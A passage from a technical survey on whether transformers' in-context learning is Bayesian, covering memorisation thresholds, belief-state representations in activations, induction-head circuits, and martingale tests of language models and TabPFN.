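|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.97 ($R^2$) | 0.99 |
| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (agreement) | 0.98 |

The last column is more striking because it compares the formula's posterior probability of memorising with a measure that Wurgaft and colleagues did not use in the fit. The formula also correctly predicted that the time until the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. The fitted penalty was smaller in wider networks, which is consistent with the finding that larger networks memorise more.

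The formula fitted three classification settings only after the researchers multiplied the estimated code size of the generalising predictor by five. The analysis also leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well, and covers only sequences from the training tasks. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway towards the memorising predictor, although the formula implies that they should reach it. Lowering the learning rate during training helped in some cases, but small changes to the schedule could remove much of the benefit.

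Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that networks above the threshold only become more like ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors at once, but approached the memorising one faster. For example, if a network's distance to ridge regression falls from 0.10 to 0.08 while its distance to the memorising predictor falls from 0.30 to 0.20, it has moved closer to both, but its relative position has shifted towards the memorising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues expect such networks to abandon ridge regression eventually. Their runs were too short to show this, and used far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues' threshold of more than 16,000.

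### Whether this rescues the Bayesian account

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that one should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. The generalising predictor is optimal for the wider distribution, and a learner with a strong enough preference for simplicity would be right to adopt it even though its training loss is higher. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, assuming the learner has this preference and accumulates evidence slowly.

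This account explains well which prior a network will follow, but it doesn't restore the original claim that meta-training pushes a network to the posterior predictive for its training tasks. It claims instead that training itself resembles Bayesian updating over strategies. The resemblance is loose, because Bayes' rule would count all the evidence, while with $\alpha=0.5$, 10,000 steps of training count for only 100 times as much as one step. The three fitted numbers therefore partly reflect how far training departs from Bayes' rule.

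The combined predictor also updates incompletely on the prompt. Its two weights depend only on training, whereas a Bayesian who was unsure whether tasks came from the list or from the wide distribution would change the weights as examples arrived. In the earlier example with training slopes 0.5 and 2, after 64 examples on a line of slope 1, the memorising estimate is 0.50 and the generalising estimate is 0.98. Fixed, equal weights give an average of 0.74. A full Bayesian update from equal starting weights would give 0.98, because the examples are by then about 450 times as probable under the wide prior as under the list.

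The fading of generalisation suggests that real networks behave more like the predictor with fixed weights. A network that kept both strategies and used the prompt to choose between them would lose little on new tasks, because a few dozen examples would rule out every task on the training list. Park and colleagues' networks lost performance on new chains, and weights fitted on familiar chains predicted this decline. A fixed mixture of two Bayesian predictors generally doesn't follow from any single prior over tasks, so during the transition a network can fail the stricter test that all its predictions fit one prior, even if it passes before and after.

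### Recovering a network's own prior

All these comparisons start from predictions, and different posteriors can produce the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues instead estimate the prior and posterior over tasks that a network's predictions imply. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, needs only the network's ability to generate sequences:

1. Give the network a prompt and sample the next item from its prediction.
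2. Add that item to the sequence and repeat until the sequence is long.
3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence.
4. Start again from the same prompt many times and collect the estimates.

The spread of the estimates approximates the posterior after that prompt. Starting from an empty prompt gives the prior.

Suppose the prompt is three heads and a tail, and the network has learned the uniform prior exactly. The predicted probability of heads starts at 2/3, but each continuation settles at its own long-run frequency of heads because the network updates its predictions on the flips it generates. Across continuations, these frequencies have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.18, the same as the posterior. If the network instead predicted 2/3 for every flip, nearly every long continuation would have a frequency near 2/3. The spread of the frequencies therefore shows whether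 the first prediction reflects uncertainty about the coin.

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases and recovered a prior close to uniform. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the recovered posterior was also close to the exact posterior.

They then studied urns with 12 kinds of ball, linear regression with eight variables and Markov chains with ten states. They estimated the urn task from the ball frequencies in the completed sequence, and the Markov chain task from the transition counts. For regression, they supplied random inputs, used the network to generate the outputs, and fitted the regression weights by least squares.

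With lists of four or eight tasks, the recovered priors were concentrated near the listed tasks. After prompts from those tasks, the recovered posteriors matched the memorising predictor's, though less clearly for Markov chains. As the lists grew, the posteriors moved towards those of the generalising predictor in all three families. At intermediate list lengths, they approached the generalising posterior early in training and later moved towards the memorising one. The threshold and the fading of generalisation are therefore not just by-products of comparing average predictions. For urns, the threshold appeared in the posteriors but not in the predictions at the same prompt length.

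On regression prompts from unfamiliar tasks, however, the posterior recovered from a network trained on eight tasks matched neither the memorising predictor's nor the generalising predictor's. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the network may follow neither posterior on such prompts, or that the method may fail there, but they cannot say which is right.

The method assumes that a continuation eventually behaves as if one fixed task had produced it. If the network's answers instead drifted back towards its training tasks as the continuation grew longer, the fitted weights would reflect that drift as well as the prompt, and would not describe the posterior after the prompt. Aswadi and colleagues have not verified this assumption for their trained networks. The results that match independently calculated posteriors also depend on it, but the match makes them more credible. The results for unfamiliar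 regression prompts have no such support. Interpreting them requires knowing whether a network's predictions stay consistent as it adds its own data, which researchers can check by testing the martingale property.

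## What the networks compute internally

A network can match the posterior predictive without computing a posterior, just as a program can for coin flips by counting heads and tails. Aswadi and colleagues estimated posteriors from the sequences a network generates, without looking inside it. Other researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a sequence, to learn whether they encode a posterior, how the layers compute it, and whether the predictions depend on it.

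### Belief states

Many of these experiments use hidden Markov models, as Xie and colleagues' theory does. If every training sequence comes from the same hidden Markov model, the only thing to infer is the current hidden state, because there is no latent task. The posterior over that state is called the belief state.

One such model, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In one version, the state stays the same at each step with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The new state then emits its own letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2.

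Before any symbols, each state has probability 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the belief state becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The hidden state may then change, so the probabilities just before the second symbol are (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). Suppose the second symbol is B. Multiplying by the probability that each state emits B gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, and dividing by their total gives the new belief state, (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). In matrix form, the update on seeing a symbol $x$ is

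$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief state, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and the entries of $T^{(x)}$ are the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting $x$.

### Reading beliefs from activations

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Nearby points give similar predictions about the future (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). For Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

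In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this fractal in a transformer trained to predict Mess3 symbols. They used linear regression to estimate the exact belief state from 64 activations recorded at each position, and the estimates reproduced the fractal.

Several checks suggest that the regression did not create the pattern by itself. When Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20% of the sequences still worked on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the estimates improved as the log loss fell.

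A second experiment tested whether a transformer represents information that isn't needed for predicting the next bit. The source repeatedly produces three bits: two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help to predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-bit prediction. Distances between the exact belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%.

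Here Shai and colleagues could recover the belief states only from all the layers together. They suggest that the network can discard distinctions before the final layer if the next prediction doesn't depend on them. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't guarantee that a linear readout will recover them. They cite later work that found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks.

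These sources had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved closer to language and used a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. In layers 9 to 11, the average activations for the eight states followed the order of the ring, but the ring was not the dominant pattern. The order could also reflect short-term memory, because just after a change the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring.

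### How attention combines evidence

The exact update computes each belief state from the one before, whereas attention processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers deal with this on Mess3. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each symbol:

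$$\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief state before any evidence, and each bracket is the change that symbol $z_s$ alone would make to the belief about the current state $S_d$.

In the example above, B alone changes the probabilities by (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13). The earlier A alone would have changed them by (0.27, −0.13, −0.13), but the state may have changed since, so its effect is multiplied by 0.55. Adding both changes to the starting probability of 1/3 for each state gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), close to the exact (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The approximation is worse when evidence repeats. After a long run of A's, it gives the first state a probability of 0.93, while the exact value is 0.82. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then adjusts these sums towards the exact belief states.

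The factor of 0.55 is $1-3x$, where $x=0.15$ is the probability of moving to each of the other states. The theory implies that attention to a symbol is multiplied by this factor with each further step back, and the trained attention weights closely matched this.

A stricter test uses values of $x$ above 1/3, which make the factor negative. With $x=0.45$, for example, the state almost always changes. An A one step back is then evidence against the first state, while an A two steps back is weak evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head, which computes one set of weights, can't produce the alternating signs. As predicted, transformers with one head learned an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

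The predicted sums matched the activations best when each state emitted its own letter with probability between 0.2 and 0.6. Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully explain how the feed-forward layer makes its correction.

### Counting circuits

When each sequence comes from a different Markov chain, the network has to infer a latent task again. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on chains with two or three symbols and uniformly distributed transition probabilities. Suppose the current symbol has appeared and been followed by another symbol $N$ times, and $c$ of those times the next symbol was $j$. With $k$ symbols, the Bayesian probability of $j$ is

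$$\frac{c+1}{N+k}.$$

For coins, this add-one rule gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the earlier A's were followed by B, C and B, so the rule gives B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6.

Edelman and colleagues show how two attention layers can collect these counts:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of the symbol there.
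2. In the second layer, the final A attends to every position that stored an A. These positions hold B, C and B.
3. Attention averages the symbols at those positions, which gives B a weight of 2/3 and C a weight of 1/3.

The trained networks developed the same attention patterns. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head because it combines all earlier occurrences instead of copying from one.

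The average in step 3 is the raw frequency, which gives A a probability of zero. The add-one rule mixes this frequency with a uniform guess:

$$\frac{c+1}{N+k}=\frac{N}{N+k}\cdot\frac cN+\frac{k}{N+k}\cdot\frac1k.$$

In the example, $N$ and $k$ are both 3, so the two parts have equal weight. But the network can't determine $N$ from the average alone, so it needs another way to get the weights right. In principle, the head could also attend to $k$ dummy entries, one for each symbol, with the same weight as a real match. Edelman and colleagues' construction produces only the raw frequencies. The trained networks came close to the exact predictor's performance, but this doesn't show how they treat small counts, because the two formulas nearly agree on long sequences.

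The networks first gave every symbol equal probability, then used symbol frequencies, and then switched abruptly to using transitions between symbols. They learned to use transitions sooner when Edelman and colleagues trained them on chains whose symbol frequencies did not help prediction. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this study assumed unlimited training data and did not test how well the networks perform under a changed prior.

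The Mamba layer that Bondaschi and colleagues analysed keeps running totals instead, which preserve the number of occurrences that an average loses.

The counts and the prior together determine the posterior exactly, but neither circuit stores a list of possible chains and their probabilities. Whether storing counts amounts to representing a posterior therefore depends partly on how "representing" is defined. Experiments can still test whether the predictions depend on the stored counts as Bayes' rule requires.

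### Tasks too varied to memorise

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed tasks with known posteriors and too many possibilities to memorise. In one, each sequence reveals pairs from a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ such matchings. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, and the Bayesian prediction for a new input gives each a probability of 1/5. The entropy of this prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits.

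In another task, each sequence begins with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols, followed by 20 observations. The network has to use the transition and emission probabilities in the description to update its predictions.

The main measure was the average difference in entropy between the network's prediction and the exact one. It was 0.003 bits for the matchings and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov models. Predictions with the same entropy can favour different outcomes, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured KL divergences. These averaged about 0.001 bits for new inputs in the matching task and 0.0002 bits for the hidden Markov models.

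Some of the reported details conflict. For the hidden Markov models, the paper reports an average total variation distance of 0.018. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions assign to any set of outcomes. But given the reported divergence, Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance to at most about 0.007. The paper also sometimes describes the target in this task as the next symbol and sometimes as the current hidden state. This matters because only a network trained on symbols would have to learn to track the hidden state without having it as a training target.

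On sequences of 50 observations, the entropy error grew to 0.029 bits, almost 400 times its value at the training length. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network learned an update rule that works at any position, because the error grew smoothly, with no jump after 20 observations. But an exact rule would not become less accurate on longer sequences, so the network's rule is at best approximate.

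They propose that the parts of a transformer have different roles:

- Keys in the first layer give each input token its own nearly independent direction, so later computations can address it separately.
- Attention in deeper layers focuses increasingly on the possibilities that the evidence still allows.
- Feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. A linear readout of the posterior's entropy improved most across these layers.

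Agarwal and colleagues tested which parts of the network matter by removing them one at a time, a method known as ablation. In the matching task, removing any layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer was especially important. For the hidden Markov models, they trained a variant without attention in the top two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits on 20 observations but 1.8 bits on 50.

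These experiments show that the network depends on the parts, but they don't show what each part computes. The entropy readout is also weak evidence for a posterior in the matching task. If inputs never repeat, the entropy depends only on how many pairs have appeared, so activations that seem to track uncertainty might just track position.

### Comparing architectures

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inference: accumulating evidence about something fixed, updating a belief about a hidden state as it changes, and retrieving an item by its content. The matchings and hidden Markov models test the first two, and a recall task with 16 pairs of cues and targets tests the third. They also tested plain feed-forward networks, which have neither attention nor a recurrent memory.

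| Network | Matchings: entropy error | Hidden Markov models: entropy error | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | at chance |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that transformers can do all three kinds of inference, Mamba can do the first two, and LSTMs can do only the first. On the recall task, Mamba needed 2.5 times as much training as the transformer.

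The table is less reliable as a ranking of architectures. The transformer with an error of 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov models was about the same size as the one in the table, whose error was roughly 650 times larger. Design and training choices therefore mattered far more than the difference between the transformer and Mamba.

The conclusion about LSTMs also seems too broad. The LSTMs that Genewein and colleagues trained were near-optimal at predicting coins that changed without warning, a task that requires a belief about something that changes. The hidden Markov task may have been harder because the rules of change were different in every sequence. On the recall task, the pairs take at most 256 bits to store, so the LSTM probably failed to learn how to retrieve them rather than ran out of memory. Agarwal and colleagues note that the results depend on their training procedure.

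### When extra layers help

Raj and Reddy compared deep networks with one-layer networks that can gather the same total amount of information from the examples. Each layer of a deep network extracts a few numbers from every example, averages them and adds the result to a running summary of the task. What the next layer extracts can depend on this summary, whereas what a one-layer network extracts is fixed in advance.

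Working in stages helps only if early results change what is worth measuring next, and with a Gaussian prior they don't. In the earlier regression problem with three examples, the slope's posterior variance was 1/4 whatever the outputs were, because it depended only on the inputs and the noise level. Raj and Reddy show that in such cases several layers can do no better than one.

This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that deeper networks do better on larger Gaussian-process datasets. Their networks need many layers to do a matrix calculation, which Raj and Reddy avoid by assuming unlimited examples with a known distribution of inputs.

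Depth helps when the possible tasks form a tree. Suppose three successive two-way choices lead to eight tasks. A deep network can measure the first branching point, follow the indicated branch and repeat, identifying the task in three measurements. A one-layer network that measured every branching point separately would need seven, because the tree has seven branching points.

Trained transformers with linear attention matched the theory's quantitative predictions. By altering the keys inside these networks, Raj and Reddy also showed that the summary in the intermediate layers controls what later layers extract.

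### Decoding and use

The main objection to much of this evidence is that a network may not use a quantity that researchers can decode from its activations. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their transformer used the belief states. Mikulik and colleagues had already shown, with untrained LSTMs, how easily a readout can succeed when the network has learned nothing.

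*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found the same problem in small transformers trained on hidden Markov models with four states. A linear readout recovered 78% to 93% of the variation in the exact beliefs. But it did about as well on untrained transformers, and a readout from the last four symbols alone was at least as accurate. The beliefs that Shai and colleagues decoded did become more accurate during training, but that doesn't show that the network used them.

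To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change as they should. X replaced a network's activations at one position with those from another sequence. When the symbols clearly indicated the hidden states, activations from a different state changed the predictions much more than activations from the same state. When the symbols were nearly uninformative, this difference was about 110 times smaller. Part of this decline is expected, because the exact predictions also vary less between states then.

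In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. They decoded its beliefs by ordinary linear regression, then shifted the activations along the directions the regression found. The readout was extremely accurate, but the shifts barely changed the transformer's predictions.

They attribute this to how regression assigns weights. If the activations vary independently along several directions, the weight of each direction is its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. In this network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for more than 90% of the squared weights.

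Ridge regression adds a constant to each variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the weights in the example become about 0.1 and 0.5. Emneby and colleagues tried a range of penalties and chose the one whose directions changed the predictions most accurately. The resulting readout's error was about 40 times larger than the ordinary readout's. But when they used it to shift the activations from one belief to another, the predictions mostly changed as the exact calculation requires, with an error about 110 times smaller than with the ordinary readout.

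A separate method searched directly for directions that change the predictions. It found a plane within 29 degrees of the ridge readout's plane and almost at right angles to the ordinary readout's. This is good evidence that the transformer uses a representation of the belief state, but the most accurate readout may not find that representation. Testing on new sequences doesn't solve this problem, because the ordinary readout was still more accurate on them.

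Emneby and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model from 2023, when they decoded people's birth years. A birth year is a stored fact, so this experiment doesn't show that the model has a posterior over latent tasks.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested whether changing one internal belief alters two predictions consistently. Each of their short sequences contains three symbols in random order. One stands for a cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for effects that each match the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause has the matching value, two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree give even odds.

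The 45 trained transformers each had about 4,000 parameters. Attention averaged the symbols seen so far, so one direction in the activations showed which cause the evidence favoured but not how many effects supported it. The final normalisation added the information about the count. Once two of the three variables had appeared, the parts of the activations that identified them partly cancelled, which made the total activation vector smaller. Normalisation divides by the size of that vector, so it amplified the evidence about the cause.

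For one set of symbols, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects. The networks still combined the evidence in the right direction, but they amplified it too little and underestimated the odds when the effects agreed.

The researchers then shifted the activations along the belief direction after one effect had appeared. If such a shift raises the probability of the matching cause from 0.80 to 0.94, Bayes' rule requires the probability that the second effect also matches to rise from 0.68 to 0.76. The networks' two predictions closely followed this relationship across the range of shifts. Shifting a quantity that merely correlated with the cause would be unlikely to move both predictions in the right proportion. Mohammadpour and Franke caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models.

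## Whether predictions stay consistent when a model continues its own data

Researchers can test whether a model's predictions fit together by letting it continue its own data and checking whether the predictions drift on average.

### The martingale property

After three heads and a tail, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3. One more flip will change this to 5/7 if it is heads or 4/7 if it is tails. Weighting the two results by how likely each flip is gives

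$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac57+\tfrac13\times\tfrac47=\tfrac23.$$

An imagined flip leaves the prediction unchanged on average, as it should, because it adds no information about the coin.

The martingale property requires this after every prefix and for every event $A$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{n+1}(A)\mid x_{1:n}\big]=P_n(A).$$

Here $P_n$ is the prediction after $n$ items, and the average is over the next item, drawn from $P_n$. Falck and colleagues use an equivalent condition, that all future items have the same distribution given the data so far.

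A predictor that overreacts to evidence fails this test. Suppose it squares the Bayesian odds, so that 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1 and heads gets a probability of 0.80. Another head would raise this to 0.86, and a tail would lower it to 0.64. The average is $0.80\times0.86+0.20\times0.64\approx0.82$, so the predictor's probability of heads rises on average without any real flip. If it keeps continuing the sequence, it eventually produces the same face every time.

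Exchangeable predictions always have the martingale property. If swapping the next two items never changes the probability of a sequence, the second item must have the same distribution as the first. For coin flips, the property is equivalent to one of Fortini and Petrone's two conditions for Bayesian prediction, namely that heads-then-tails must be as probable as tails-then-heads after any prefix.

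Their other condition, that predictions depend only on the counts, can fail even when the martingale property holds. For example, a rule can discount old flips by moving its prediction a fifth of the way towards each new one. A prediction of $p$ for heads becomes $0.8p+0.2$ after a head and $0.8p$ after a tail. The average prediction after the next flip is $p\,(0.8p+0.2)+(1-p)\,0.8p=p$, so the rule has the martingale property. But if it starts at 1/2, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.096 and tails-heads-heads 0.104, whereas any prior over coins would make the two equal. The martingale property is necessary for exchangeability, but it is therefore not sufficient.

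Joseph Doob proved that predictions with this property also converge as a continuation gets longer. Each continuation has its own limit, as in the predictive Monte Carlo of Aswadi and colleagues, and statisticians call the distribution of these limits the martingale posterior. For an exact Bayesian, this distribution is the ordinary posterior. Its spread measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The randomness that remains once the limit is known is aleatoric uncertainty.

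A martingale posterior can be absurd, as the discounting rule shows. The rule's predicted probability of heads can only converge to 0 or 1, because each flip would keep moving any other value. After three heads and a tail, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.595, so in about 60% of its continuations every flip from some point on is heads, even though the data already include a tail.

### Tests on language models

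Falck and colleagues illustrate why consistency matters with a drug trial of 100 patients. After 50 results, a company asks a language model to generate the other 50 and uses the completed data to decide whether to stop early. If the generated results shift the predicted success rate on average, the prediction has changed without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination".

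They tested Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, so the results may not hold for current models. There were three kinds of data:

- Coin flips had a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.
- Numbers came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1.
- Records of an invented disease listed whether each patient had a fever and whether they had the disease. The probability of disease was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without one.

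The prompts stated that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. For the coins and numbers, each model saw 20, 50 or 100 observations and generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data. Falck and colleagues then calculated three statistics:

- The first compares the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half, to detect drift.
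- The second checks whether an item is more closely related to its immediate successor than to later items. In exchangeable data, all pairs are equally related.
- The third is the spread of the parameter estimates from different continuations, which should shrink as the model sees more data.

For comparison, they generated continuations from an exact Bayesian predictor and calculated the range that chance alone would produce. The choice of prior hardly affected this range, because the models already had enough data to outweigh the prior.

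In the coin experiments, most models stayed within the range when the continuations were short. The main exception was GPT-4, which fell outside the range for biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures became more common when the continuations were twice as long as the data. In an extra test with 100 observed flips and 1,000 generated ones, the models that Falck and colleagues could run themselves drifted steadily towards producing more 1s.

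The other data caused failures even on short continuations. For numbers with a mean of −1, every model in the comparison except GPT-3.5 failed, though the models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the disease records.

GPT-3.5's predictions for the numbers were stable, but they did not match those of a Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 and is unsure of the mean. Such a Bayesian must predict a variance above 1, whereas the numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71.

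The third statistic also differed from the Bayesian pattern. For a coin, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the expected rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips, but its spread was unusually large later. A strong prior near the true bias could explain only the overconfidence, because it would make the later spread unusually small.

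Long continuations are a harsh test of any approximation. If a model goes wrong on 1% of items, 22% of 25-item continuations and 63% of 100-item continuations contain an error. For this reason, Falck and colleagues emphasise short continuations and discard outliers. Their best evidence is therefore the failures on short continuations. These failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction for data that the model takes to be exchangeable, but they don't show that the models' predictions were far from Bayesian.

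### The cost of order sensitivity

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that an inconsistent predictor can still be accurate. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025) that language models aren't exchangeable, and ask how much extra log loss this causes.

They compare a model's prediction for one ordering of the examples with its average prediction over many orderings. If $b$ is the Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction for ordering $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of these, then

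$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D(b\,\|\,q_g)=D(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J.$$

The left-hand side is the average gap to Bayes for a single ordering. $J$ is the part of that gap that averaging the predictions over orderings would remove, and it can't be negative. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 2/3 and the model gives 0.60 for one ordering and 0.72 for another. The average gap is 0.0117 bits. The averaged prediction, 0.66, has a gap of 0.0001 bits, so order sensitivity accounts for nearly all of the average gap.

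Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. After 256 coin flips, the gap for a single ordering was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. For sequences with four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures cover the whole gap, including the part due to order. Before calculating them, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the predictions.

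Such small gaps after 256 flips aren't evidence for Bayes over other methods, because by then the raw frequency fits the models about equally well. Short sequences better distinguish Bayesian prediction from the raw frequency. After four flips, the smaller model's averaged prediction was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian one and 0.134 bits closer to it than to the raw frequency. But the raw frequency gives unseen outcomes no probability, so any sensible smoothing would fit better. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 9% of probability that the model put on tokens other than 0 and 1.

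Predictions on regression problems were much less accurate. After four examples, the smaller model's forecast of the next digit was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast, though still closer to it than to a least-squares forecast, which ignores uncertainty about the slope. After 100 examples, the gap from the Bayesian forecast was 0.13 bits.

How much order affects the loss also depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging the smaller model's predictions over 16 orderings of the examples reduced the loss by about 0.003 bits per question. On questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging reduced it by 0.15 bits per token for the same model but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

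This reply defends the claim that outputs can be close to the posterior predictive on typical data, at least for long runs of coin flips, but not the stricter claim that all the predictions fit one prior. Even with a gap of 0.011 bits, the probabilities a model gives for two orderings of the same flips can typically differ by up to 0.12.

Small errors can also add up when a model continues its own data. Suppose a predictor adds 0.01 to the uniform-prior Bayesian's probability of heads. Near 1/2, this raises the expected log loss by about 0.0003 bits per flip, which few experiments would detect. But if the predictor starts from 50 heads and 50 tails and generates 1,000 flips, its prediction rises by about 0.024 on average. The 0.01 error may matter little for predicting the next real patient in the drug trial, but it would bias the results that the model generates.

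### When a Bayesian should care about order

Another reply is that a coherent Bayesian need not treat the data as exchangeable. Any model that predicts one item at a time defines a probability for every whole sequence, so its forecast for one particular future flip can't change on average as it generates more data. The martingale property requires forecasts for different flips to agree on average, and a Bayesian may have reason to expect them to differ.

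Suppose a Bayesian thinks that before each flip there is a 10% chance that someone replaces the coin with a new one, whose expected bias is 1/2. If the expected bias of the current coin is 2/3, the probability of heads is 0.65 on the next flip, 0.56 on the tenth and 0.51 on the twenty-fifth. Because these probabilities differ, this Bayesian fails the martingale test. They also give recent flips more weight, because these are more likely to have come from the current coin. The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on changing coins ought to fail the test for the same reason.

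Order also matters when a Bayesian is uncertain about a Markov chain, because the evidence is in the transitions between symbols. Heads-heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads-heads have the same counts of heads and tails but different transitions, so a Bayesian can give them different probabilities. The estimated transition probabilities settle down, but the prediction for the next symbol keeps changing with the current symbol.

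This reply does defend the general idea that a language model could be Bayesian, since most text is not exchangeable and a model trained on it should allow for changes. Falck and colleagues themselves note that Xie and colleagues' Bayesian predictor, which uses hidden Markov models, isn't strictly exchangeable.

It is less successful at explaining their experiments. The prompts said that the observations were independent and came from one distribution, so the Bayesian would have to doubt the prompt. The doubts would also have to predict the failures that occurred. A suspicion that the coin might change would pull forecasts towards the average bias of a new coin. To explain the drift towards 1s, the prior would have to favour new coins that often land on 1. Suspecting that the mean of the normal distribution might change would raise the predicted variance, while GPT-3.5's was too low. Unless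 someone specifies such a prior in advance, the reply could excuse almost any failure. (The next section covers measurements of how language models discount old evidence.)

### Tests on TabPFN

This explanation doesn't apply to TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network for tables. In its simulated training data, the rows of each table are independent draws from one source, and by design, its predictions don't depend on their order. If it computed the posterior predictive exactly, its predictions would have the martingale property.

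In *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025), Nagler and Rügamer wanted such a posterior for quantities like the predicted mean. Aswadi and colleagues report that Nagler and Rügamer found violations in TabPFN and therefore used it only for the first prediction, then switched to an updating rule that has the property exactly. *PFN-TS* (2026) also states that neither TabPFN nor a similar network, TabICL, has the exact property.

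In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025) used TabPFN at every step and tested a weaker condition, which allows some drift at each step provided the total over an endless continuation is finite. They started with 100 rows, each with two features and a yes-or-no label, and let TabPFN generate labels for up to about 1,000 more. They measured the absolute difference at intervals between the current prediction and the average prediction after one more generated label, and estimated the running total of these differences.

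The total kept growing, which suggests a violation, but Ng and colleagues couldn't tell real drift from rounding error. By the end, the differences were smaller than the network's numerical precision. Because the total adds absolute values, rounding errors never cancel. If every measured difference were a rounding error of one in a million, the total would still grow without limit.

Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested a related condition in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*. It also limits the total drift, but averages it over possible continuations. They had to estimate each drift from random samples, and the sampling noise was larger than the drift itself, so this test was inconclusive too.

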